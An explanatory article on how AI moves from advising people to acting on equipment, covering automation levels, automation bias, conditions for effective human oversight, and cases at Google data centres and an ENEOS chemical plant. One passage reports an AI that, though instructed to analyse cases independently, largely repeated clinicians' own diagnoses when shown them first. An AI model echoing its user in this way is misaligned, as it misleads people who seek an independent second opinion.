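# Human final decisions and autonomous AI action through connected devices and robots

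## From analysing data to acting on it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that analyses data about physical equipment can provide *decision support*, in which it recommends an action and a person decides and acts. It can also take *autonomous action*, in which it selects an action and carries it out without a person approving that action. The same model can serve in either arrangement, depending on whether its output is shown to a person or sent to a machine as a command.

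Engineers call the computers that run physical processes operational technology. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) includes industrial control systems, building automation, transport systems and door-access systems in this category. According to the guide, these systems differ from office computers largely because their program logic directly affects the physical world, so a fault can injure people, damage the environment or halt production. A wrong command to a valve can do harm without anyone reading it, whereas a wrong figure in a spreadsheet does harm only once somebody relies on it.

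### One cycle at a pumping station

In a hypothetical pumping station, four electric pumps lift rainwater out of a low-lying town into a river. The water utility that owns the station has bought a model that predicts pump failures. At first the model only advises the station's engineer, who decides whether to stop a pump and send for a mechanic. Later the utility lets the model shut down pumps and operate valves by itself. Throughout, the utility is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations, as distinct from the firm that developed it.

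Suppose a bearing in pump 3 is wearing out. A sensor, a device that turns a physical quantity into a signal, detects stronger vibration in the pump's housing. The signal travels over a network to a controller and then to the model, which compares it with readings from past failures and estimates a 70 per cent chance that the pump will fail within a day. This estimate is analysis, and a decision is still needed on whether to keep the pump running, slow it down or stop it. If the decision is to stop it, a command goes through the controller to the actuators, which turn commands into physical effects. A breaker cuts the current to the motor, and a motorised valve closes the outlet pipe. Water in the intake basin begins to rise because only three of the four pumps are still running. A level sensor detects the rise, and the cycle starts again.

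NIST's glossary entry *Control Loop* describes this circuit without any AI. Sensors send measurements to a controller, which works out new signals from its set points (the target values) and sends them to the actuators. Disturbances in the process then produce new measurements. The cycle is a *closed loop* when no person has to complete any part of it. Pumping stations had closed loops long before they had machine learning, such as a float switch that starts a pump when the water reaches a mark. A technician chose that mark and can point to it, whereas the failure model learned its patterns from data, and nobody wrote down which pattern of vibration should stop a pump.

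Many of these parts belong to the *Internet of Things* (IoT), the physical devices with sensors or actuators that exchange data and commands over a network. NIST's *IoT Definitions* (2023) requires a device to have at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Ethernet. US law uses the same definition. Both the vibration sensor and a smart lock on a front door qualify.

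The computer that issues a command to a connected device can be in another building and belong to another firm, which affects who decides what the device does. Fagan, Megas and colleagues (2026), in *IoT Product Cybersecurity Guidelines for the Federal Government*, give the example of voice-activated printers, which may send speech to outside servers for processing. They warn that control of an IoT product, as well as its data, may extend beyond the buyer's own system. If the pump model runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier could change how the station behaves by updating the model, without anyone at the utility deciding on the change.

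A *robot* is a machine whose actuators move it, or the things around it, under the control of a program. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of robots into three generations. Robots from the 1950s to the 1970s repeated fixed motions without feedback from sensors, so a welding arm would make its welding motions even if the part was missing. From the 1970s to the 2000s, robots gained sensors for vision, force and touch, and reacted by if-then rules. Since the 2010s, they have used AI to plan, learn from experience and handle situations outside their original programming.

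Each stage of the cycle works on the output of the stage before it, so an early error can reach the actuators as a well-formed command. Yang and colleagues cite a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software had misclassified the situation, so the planning software pulled the car over when it should have stayed where it was. At the pumping station, a loosely mounted sensor can rattle in a way that resembles a failing bearing, and the model then flags a healthy pump for shutdown.

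If an AI model advises an engineer to stop a pump, the engineer can first check the pump by touching its housing. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, recommends training staff for this kind of check and lists human senses among the alternative sensors they can use to validate an AI system's output. If the model operates the pump's breaker itself, the engineer can check before the pump stops only if someone has built a pause into the cycle.

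### Four functions, and the trouble with a single ladder

Going through the cycle suggests that "automated" is too coarse a description of a whole station. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a finer one that researchers still use. They distinguished four classes of function that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ for each function within one system.

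In its advisory period, the pumping station acquires and analyses information with almost no human involvement. Selecting an action is still mostly up to the engineer, who compares the model's recommendation with the weather forecast and the state of the other pumps. She might then carry out her decision by pressing a button that trips the breaker and closes the valve in the right order, or by going down and turning a handwheel. A utility can therefore automate the physical work thoroughly and still leave the whole choice to a person. Some warehouses do the opposite, with software selecting the next shelf and a worker walking there to lift the box.

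Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design mainly by how its automation affects human performance, because automation changes what people do and can burden them with new coordination. Their secondary criteria were reliability and the harm a wrong decision or action could do. They did not regard more automation as better in itself. By these criteria, the right level of automation for the station's pumps may depend on the weather. A needless pump stop wastes a mechanic's time on a dry afternoon, but it removes a quarter of the station's pumping capacity during a cloudburst.

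The same paper contains a ten-step scale for selecting decisions and actions, which Gawron (2019) reprints in *Automation in Aviation*. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At steps 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at step 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At step 7 it acts and then informs the human. At step 8 it informs the human only if asked, at step 9 only if it decides to, and at step 10 it ignores the human.

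Scales of this kind encouraged people to describe a whole machine by one number. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended abandoning the effort to define levels of autonomy. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) quote with approval its reasoning that a mission consists of functions that change over time and often run at once, and that each can divide the work between human and computer differently. They add that it is not always clear which of two actions ranks higher on such a scale. The ten-step scale illustrates the problem, since it begins by ranking who chooses, but from step 7 upwards the computer always acts without asking and the steps differ mostly in how much the human learns about it.

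Bradshaw and colleagues also separate two meanings of autonomy that a single ladder combines: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage a task by itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA limited how far the early Mars rovers could use their abilities because a failure would have cost so much, and a large team of engineers directed them closely instead. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call the reverse, giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, over-trust. When the utility moves the pumping station's model from giving advice to controlling the breakers, it gives the model more freedom, but the model may be no better at predicting failures than it was before.

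Wickens, one of the three researchers who proposed the four functions, answers critics of the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of the underlying model can address some of the doubts about its usefulness to designers. The two sides are closer on this point than the word "myths" suggests, because the criticism of using a single number does not apply to a model that gives each function its own setting. The middle of the old ladder also remains useful, since the final decision passes from the person to the machine somewhere between steps 5 and 7.

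### Who makes the last choice

Five arrangements cover the range from human final decisions to autonomous AI action. They resemble a 1995 list by the researchers Endsley and Kiris, which Gawron summarises. That list runs from no automation to full automation, and in between are systems that need a human's agreement, followed by systems that a human can only veto. The table applies the five arrangements to a prediction that pump 3 is about to fail.

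| Arrangement | What happens at the station | Who makes the last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The model recommends a stop. The engineer decides, and operates the pump herself. | The engineer |
| Approval before action | The model prepares the stop and waits until the engineer says yes. | The engineer |
| Veto window | The model announces a stop in ten minutes and carries it out unless the engineer says no. | The engineer if she answers in time, otherwise the system |
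| Supervision | The model stops the pump at once. The engineer watches and can intervene. | The system, subject to her correction |
| Unsupervised action | The model stops the pump, and nobody is in a position to intervene in time. | The system |

Decision support and approval before action both leave the final decision to a person. With decision support, the person must also carry out the action, whereas with approval the system acts after a single click, and no one can tell from the click whether the person studied the readings. People also tend to follow automated advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong, which is known as automation bias, so leaving the final decision to a person does not guarantee an independent judgement.

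When a system gives people a veto window, silence counts as consent. The pump stops whether the engineer read the announcement and agreed, was on the telephone or had gone home. Unless the utility also records whether anyone opened the message, it cannot establish afterwards whether a person took part in the decision.

Whether a person can supervise a device depends on whether they have time to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence*, Koen Cobbaert's chapter for the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), whose members work on the regulation of medical products, reserves the word "autonomous" for devices that give people no means of intervening in time. In hybrid devices, people have direct or supervisory control over some functions and none over others. By this standard, if a valve closes in five seconds and the control room engineer needs a minute to read the alarm, she does not supervise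 the valve, whatever her job title. She may still be able to supervise the slow rise of water in the basin. Takeover, in which control passes from an automated system to a person during operation, also takes time.

Leaving people out of real-time control can be safer. Cobbaert gives the example of a machine-learning robot for eye surgery, where a human may not perceive or decide well enough to control the movements as they happen. He recommends continuous oversight of such a robot, with periodic reviews of outcomes for individual patients or groups of patients, so that people judge its record over many operations rather than each movement.

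CISA and its partners are more cautious about industrial plants. They say predictive models typically run close to the equipment, with some small ones already running on controllers, while large language models (the kind behind chatbots) are typically used in the business offices, on data exported from the plant. One of their examples, a maintenance model that produces recommendations and can read the plant's data but cannot write to its controls, matches the pumping station in its first period. They urge caution with "active" AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it, and they advise owners to limit such control where no human is in the loop. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings. The guidance is voluntary and does not ban active control.

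Another of the agencies' examples, a fictional plan to predict failures in an industrial generator, helps explain their caution. The risk they list there is that someone replaces equipment too early. Bad advice has that result when a person still schedules the repair, but at the pumping station in its later period, the same mistake can cause a flood.

### The decisions that remain

When people ask who is responsible for a flood, they may mean any of three things. *Accountability* is having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. *Moral responsibility* is deserving blame or credit for what one did or allowed to happen. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm. The three can fall on different parties. A utility may owe the householders money even though no individual in it deserves blame, and a manager may have to explain to the town council a failure she could not have foreseen.

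The engineering literature is firm on the general principle that humans are responsible. CISA and its partners write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of the plant. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people can bear responsibility for consequences, and that only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. Both statements exclude the model as the responsible party, but neither identifies which person is responsible.

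When no person decides the individual case, which human decisions remain, and who made them? A pumping station offers many candidates. Suppose a model there issues one prediction per pump per minute, or 5,760 a day, which is too many for an engineer to consider each one. One stormy night it misreads the rattle of a loose sensor and stops pump 3, and cellars flood. The engineer is asleep, as her rota allows. Months earlier, somebody at the utility connected the model to the breakers, and somebody set 60 per cent as the probability at which it may stop a pump. The developer's staff chose which past failures it would learn from, a manager decided that the night shift did not need an engineer, and a technician fitted the sensor.

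## How people decide on an AI's recommendation

As long as the pumping station's model only gives advice, nothing happens to pump 3 until the engineer acts. Her screen shows the model's recommendation to stop the pump and its 70 per cent estimate. How well she decides depends on what else the screen shows, what she can find out without the model, and how much trouble it is to disagree.

Software filters, combines and scores data before an operator sees it, as Longo (2026) points out in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on emergency workers who direct swarms of drones. An engineer monitoring a motor, for example, may see a percentage and a red symbol, but not that a technician refitted the vibration sensor last week. If she checks the vibration graph, she will see readings from the same sensor that the model used, so a loose mounting will distort both the graph and the model's output.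 She could get independent evidence by feeling the housing or measuring the current drawn by the motor.

An operator may be able to accept an AI's recommendation about a pump with one click, but overriding it may require a written reason and a call to the manager. If she overrides it and the pump then fails, the log will show that she ignored a warning. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn that people who must file a report after each override may accept a wrong output because they expect to have no good explanation for overriding it.

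Checking also takes time. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019. The alarm system used no AI but relied on a human check. An employee on his third day on the job received the message "fire" without an exact location. In France, fire alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, a rule meant to prevent false callouts, so a guard first had to check the cathedral's attic, a six-minute climb. He went to the attic of the sacristy next door by mistake. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

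Automation bias includes missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission) and following wrong advice (an error of commission). People also reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The trade magazine Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that roughly 75 per cent of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. A person who checks an AI's recommendation can therefore add errors as well as remove them.

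### When a check lowers the error rate

Suppose that every recommendation is either "stop" or "keep running", and that one of the two is right. Reversing a wrong recommendation then always gives the right result, and reversing a correct one always gives the wrong result. Let *e* be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the engineer catches, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overrides. She lets through *e*(1 − *c*) of errors and adds (1 − *e*)*f* of her own, so:

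error rate after the check = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the engineer catches 40 per cent of its errors but overrides 2 per cent of its correct recommendations. In 1,000 recommendations, the model makes 50 errors. She catches 20 of them and misses 30, and she overrides 19 of the 950 correct recommendations. That leaves 49 mistakes, or 4.9 per cent, which is barely better than no check. If the developer reduces the model's error rate to 1 per cent and the engineer catches and overrides at the same rates, she catches 4 of its 10 errors but overrides about 20 correct recommendations. The final error rate is then about 2.6 per cent, more than twice what it would be without her check.

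The check lowers the error rate only if the engineer catches more errors than she adds, which requires *ec* to be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With these values of *c* and *f*, the model has to be wrong at least 4.8 per cent of the time. Improving the model can therefore make the check harmful, even if the engineer is as careful as before.

This result treats all mistakes as equally costly. If an AI error that gets through costs *A* and a wrongful override costs *B*, the check is worth having when *ecA* exceeds (1 − *e*)*fB*. For the model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, *A* must be more than about five times *B*. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to stop a pump in heavy rain, and an override keeps the pump running at reduced speed until a mechanic inspects it. If a wrong stop causes €50,000 of flooding and a needless delay causes €500 of wear, the engineer prevents four floods, saving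 €200,000, and causes 20 delays, costing €10,000, so the check is well worth having. But if an override lets a failing pump run until it seizes and floods the same cellars, the two costs are equal again and the check does harm. The utility can therefore improve the check by changing what an override does, even if the engineer becomes no more accurate.

The formula also treats *c* and *f* as fixed, which they probably are not. Sterz and colleagues cite earlier work on "learned carelessness", in which people rationally turn their attention from a reliable system to other tasks and check less if nothing goes wrong for a while. In that case *c* falls along with *e*. Frequent false alarms may have a similar effect. At the Melbourne Cricket Ground, two men allegedly carried firearms past an AI scanner and the staff who searched the people it flagged. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the staff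 may have been tired and may have lost faith in the scanner because it kept flagging harmless visitors. By contrast, when participants in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) checked an AI's entries in ten tables of emissions data, the AI's accuracy in the first three tables made no difference to how they treated the other seven. However, ten tables are a short exposure compared with months of shifts in a control room.

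### What happens when the advice is wrong

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the combined systems. The paper measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Overall, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When AI was better than people, the combination did worse than AI alone by 0.54. When people were better than AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46.

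Two tasks in their collection show how this can happen. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both, so *e* was 27 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which is worse than the AI by itself. By the formula, they must have replaced at least 5 per cent of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

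The results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers caution that laboratory set-ups may not represent how organisations use AI. But more recent clinical findings are similar. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

Such averages do not isolate the effect of wrong advice, so some researchers have planted errors in it. For the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per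 cent in each group chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points where they occurred. Training did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

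Two studies of radiologists come closer to measuring *c* and *f* directly. In the earlier one, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The later study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The other groups received GPT-4's output, errors included, as a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

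| Task and form of advice | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 20% | 20% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 46% | 18% |
| Scans, single diagnosis | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| Scans, list of five diagnoses | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| Scans, step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 6–9% |

For wrong advice, the mammogram rows count only readers who gave the correct grade, while the scan rows count everyone whose diagnosis differed from the AI's first choice. The ranges cover both right and wrong explanations from the AI. With 30 per cent of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, the formula gives an error rate of about 29 per cent for the very experienced readers and 38 per cent for the inexperienced ones, who would have done better to accept every suggestion.

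The scan results show a limit of the formula. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was wrong in 20 per cent of cases. If every radiologist who rejected a wrong diagnosis had then found the right one, the group's error rate would have been between 11 and 13 per cent. But Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so many of those who rejected a wrong diagnosis must have replaced it with another wrong one. A pump either stops or keeps running, so rejecting the wrong option leaves the right one, but when there are many possible answers, a person who notices an error still has to find the right one.

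Other experiments have found much lower rates of automation bias. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) showed it in about 7 per cent of cases. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before seeing advice from an AI. Members of the US public then switched to a wrong answer in 9 per cent of trials, and West Point cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because people who have already committed to an answer can weigh the advice against it.

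The choice of participants also affects whether a study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had paid online workers do tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did tasks from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The physicians in the 2025 trial are an exception, since diagnosis is their work.

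### What helps people catch errors

A second source of information can help if it doesn't depend on the first. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial tested the two aids together, so the gain may come from either. A traffic light also gives people another automated output to follow, and it will show green for an error that all three models share. At the pumping station, the nearest equivalent would be a second sensor of a different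 kind, with its reading shown next to the recommendation.

Explanations don't always help people decide on an AI's recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither explanations nor confidence levels affected how well people and AI performed together. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Their effect may depend on their form. Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI, while a list of five diagnoses brought no reliable gain. They suggest that radiologists can test a chain of reasoning, whereas a list can make them overlook diagnoses it leaves out.

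The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 participants, as evidence that people correct fewer errors when a correction takes extra work. Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors but also changed more entries that were right, which raised both *c* and *f* in the formula. They were still more accurate overall, but they could be less accurate than other participants when the model is seldom wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe, though it did not make it more frequent.

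Sterz and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US clinicians and a customised GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they saw the AI's view after forming their own, and 85 per cent when they saw it first. The last two scores do not differ reliably, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, so following it more closely would usually have helped clinicians. The AI's advice contained no planted errors, and the result might reverse with a less accurate AI.

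Everett and colleagues also found that clinicians' answers influenced the AI's. The AI's list contained all three of the clinician's own diagnoses in 3 per cent of a sample of cases when the AI answered first, and in 48 per cent when it was given the clinician's answer first, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. An engineer who types "I think the bearing is fine" before asking an AI for a second opinion may get an answer that repeats her own.

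### How much of the decision is left to the person

Designers often describe all such arrangements as having a "human in the loop". Chiodo and colleagues review a stricter usage, in which a human *in* the loop takes an active part in the system's operating cycle, while *on* the loop and *out of* the loop correspond roughly to supervision and unsupervised action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses a newer category, the human *over* the loop, who sets goals and limits before the system acts. Its example is a researcher whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each reply would remove the benefit of having the agent, so she writes down in advance what it may do and when it must ask her, and reviews its logs afterwards.

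Chiodo and colleagues define being in the loop more precisely using the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation, a program that can pause and ask an outside source a question. Here the source is a person, and a question counts as real only if the person's answer can change the final output. The power to halt the program does not count. This gives three types of arrangement, which they illustrate with a route planner.

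| Type | Real questions | Route planner | Pumping station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | It shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. | The model proposes a stop, and the engineer approves or rejects it. |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, and the answer is the output | It shows several routes, and the driver picks one. | The model offers stopping, slowing or inspecting the pump, and the engineer picks one. |
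| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | The driver wants to visit a sibling. After questions about dates and luggage, it may suggest the train. | The engineer reports that the sensor is new. The model asks for the motor current and revises its estimate. |

In the theory, endpoint action is a many-one reduction and involved interaction is a Turing reduction. With the same person as the oracle, a Turing reduction can solve more problems than a many-one reduction. A fixed series of questions adds little to what can be solved, because 20 yes-or-no questions are equivalent to one choice among 1,048,576 options. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could make that choice in practice, so the theory describes only what a person could contribute in principle.

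By these definitions, an engineer who can only say yes or no has a trivial role, even though she has the last word. That seems too harsh for physical equipment, where a refusal can do more than leave a program without output. If she rejects a recommendation to stop a pump, it keeps running in a storm. The formal test is more useful for identifying questions whose answers make no difference, as when a system asks for a person's judgement and then ignores it.

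Involved interaction gives people the most chances to notice mistakes and use their own knowledge, but it also makes it harder to tell afterwards who contributed what. People do not always take these chances. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians could discuss each case with the AI, but 14 of the 43 who received it as a second opinion never went beyond the required input. All 14 still changed their answers after reading its analysis.

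### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs *causal power*, the ability to change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work fails to provide this, as does a right to object if her colleagues ignore objections by default. She needs *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. She needs *self-control*, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which a severely sleep-deprived person may lack. Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. An engineer whose bonus depends on low repair bills has a reason to reject warnings she should accept.

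These conditions help explain a low value of *c*. An engineer without epistemic access does not notice the error. If she notices it but lacks causal power, *c* is still zero, because it includes only the errors she corrects. Extra training would not help an engineer if nobody reads her overrides, nor would a better override button if all she sees is a red symbol.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately do not say how much is enough. This creates a problem for epistemic access, because if the model judges bearings better than any engineer does, it is unclear what would count as "sufficient" knowledge unless the engineer has another source of evidence.

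They also hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) gives some indication of how overseers experience this. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and felt less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job, and recommends stimulating tasks, autonomy and visibly meaningful work. Approval fatigue and loss of skill can make an overseer less effective over time, even if she met all four conditions at the start.

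### Reasons to keep a human decision anyway

The utility may still have reasons to leave the decision with the engineer even if it measures *c* and *f* and finds that her check does not change the error rate.

She may know things that no sensor records, for example that divers are working near the outlet or that tonight's market is in the lowest street in town. This is an argument about accuracy, but most of the experiments above could not have detected the benefit because they gave the person and the AI the same information. The utility could test it by recording the reason for each override and counting how often an unrecorded fact made the difference. If the same facts keep coming up, the utility can add them to the model's inputs, which would weaken the argument.

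People whose cellars flood may also feel that the utility owes them reasons. Telling them that the model estimated 70 per cent explains the recommendation, but not why the utility accepted a risk to their street. An engineer who weighed the forecast against the state of the other pumps can explain that, and can admit that she got it wrong. Longo argues that meaningful human control requires people who can understand, contest and answer for what a system does. An engineer who clicked "approve" without looking can't give the householders any reasons beyond what is in the log, so this argument supports a human decision only where the person has the time and information to deliberate.

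Contestability, the ability of those affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed, does not always require a person to decide first. A lender could let a model reject a loan application and let the applicant appeal to a person. But an appeal after a flood comes too late to prevent the damage. The case for having a person decide before the system acts is therefore strongest where the effect is physical and hard to undo, provided there is time for that decision.

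Keeping a person for these reasons while presenting her as a safeguard against error is also dangerous. Chiodo and colleagues cite Green's argument that human oversight can legitimise flawed government algorithms and shield the agencies and vendors behind them. Blame may then fall on the person nearest the machine. If the engineer is there to give reasons and hear objections, the utility still needs another way to catch the model's mistakes.

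## How an advisory system is given control of equipment

An organisation can move a model from decision support to autonomous action in stages. Google did this with the cooling of its data centres, and the Japanese company ENEOS Materials did it at a chemical plant. Most of the published evidence on both comes from the companies or their suppliers.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat that a data centre's computers produce. The best setting for each machine depends on the weather, the computers' workload and the other machines' settings, and engineers cannot write a rule for every combination. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that recommended settings. Neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total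 energy use divided by that of its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits.

In a live test at one data centre, the team switched the recommendations on and off. The system cut cooling energy by 40 per cent and PUE overhead, the energy used for anything except computing, by 15 per cent.

Operators vetted these recommendations and carried them out themselves. In doing so they learned, for example, that it can be better to spread the cooling load over more machines. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they also told the developers the work took too much effort and supervision, and that the operators themselves asked whether Google could get similar savings without that work.

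The successor system controls the equipment directly. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It then selects the combination predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checks the instructions and carries them out. An operator vetting every set of instructions would have to review 288 a day.

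Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two apply before a command reaches the equipment. The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence, and the rest must pass two checks, first against constraints the operators defined and then against the local system's own. Google also monitors continuously for violations and keeps the cloud-based AI in constant communication with the site. If the AI violates a constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes, and conventional rules are available to run the cooling. Only the eighth mechanism, the operators' power to override the AI at any time, needs a person at the moment of action.

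When direct control began, cooling was 12 per cent more efficient than before Google used AI control. Nine months later, the improvement was about 30 per cent, measured in energy per ton of cooling. Both figures compare performance with a historical baseline, whereas the 40 per cent reported in 2016 came from switching recommendations on and off at one site. The higher figure therefore does not show that advice worked better. Google had also confined the new system to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for reliability.

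Gamble and Gao attribute the rise from 12 to 30 per cent to the growing amount of data, but a later trial suggests other possible causes. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a similar system on a university campus and in a mixed-use commercial building. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the measured results of actions. The AI and a conventional rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site, and the team compared hours with similar weather and demand. Under the AI, the cooling systems used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The AI's advantage grew during the trial, and the paper suggests three possible reasons: more data, software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for improvement.

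Luo and colleagues worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplied the conventional controllers, so these are also company figures, but readers can inspect their method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the two trials as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to that system's.

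Peer-reviewed studies of advanced control mostly report smaller savings than Google's 30 per cent. In *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024) expect savings of 15 to 25 per cent over rule-based control, based on their review of 56 field tests in commercial buildings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent for a production data centre.

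### The ENEOS Materials distillation column

*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a September 2026 account in Control Global sponsored by the AI's supplier, Yokogawa, describes how ENEOS Materials gave an AI control of two valves at its plant in Yokkaichi. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by distillation. Much of the process was already automatic, but operators still adjusted the two valves, at one column, about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam, and a sudden shower could upset the balance by cooling the air. Conventional controllers had not managed to do this.

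First, the team built a simulator of the column from plant data and let the AI learn there, where its mistakes could not damage anything. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then checked its behaviour against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If they found an action hard to explain or the energy benefit unclear, they trained the AI further.

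For the next six months, the AI recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The team let the AI set the valves itself only after this period. It worked within rule-based limits, the plant's existing alarms and automatic safeguards stayed active, and operators could stop the AI and return to conventional operation.

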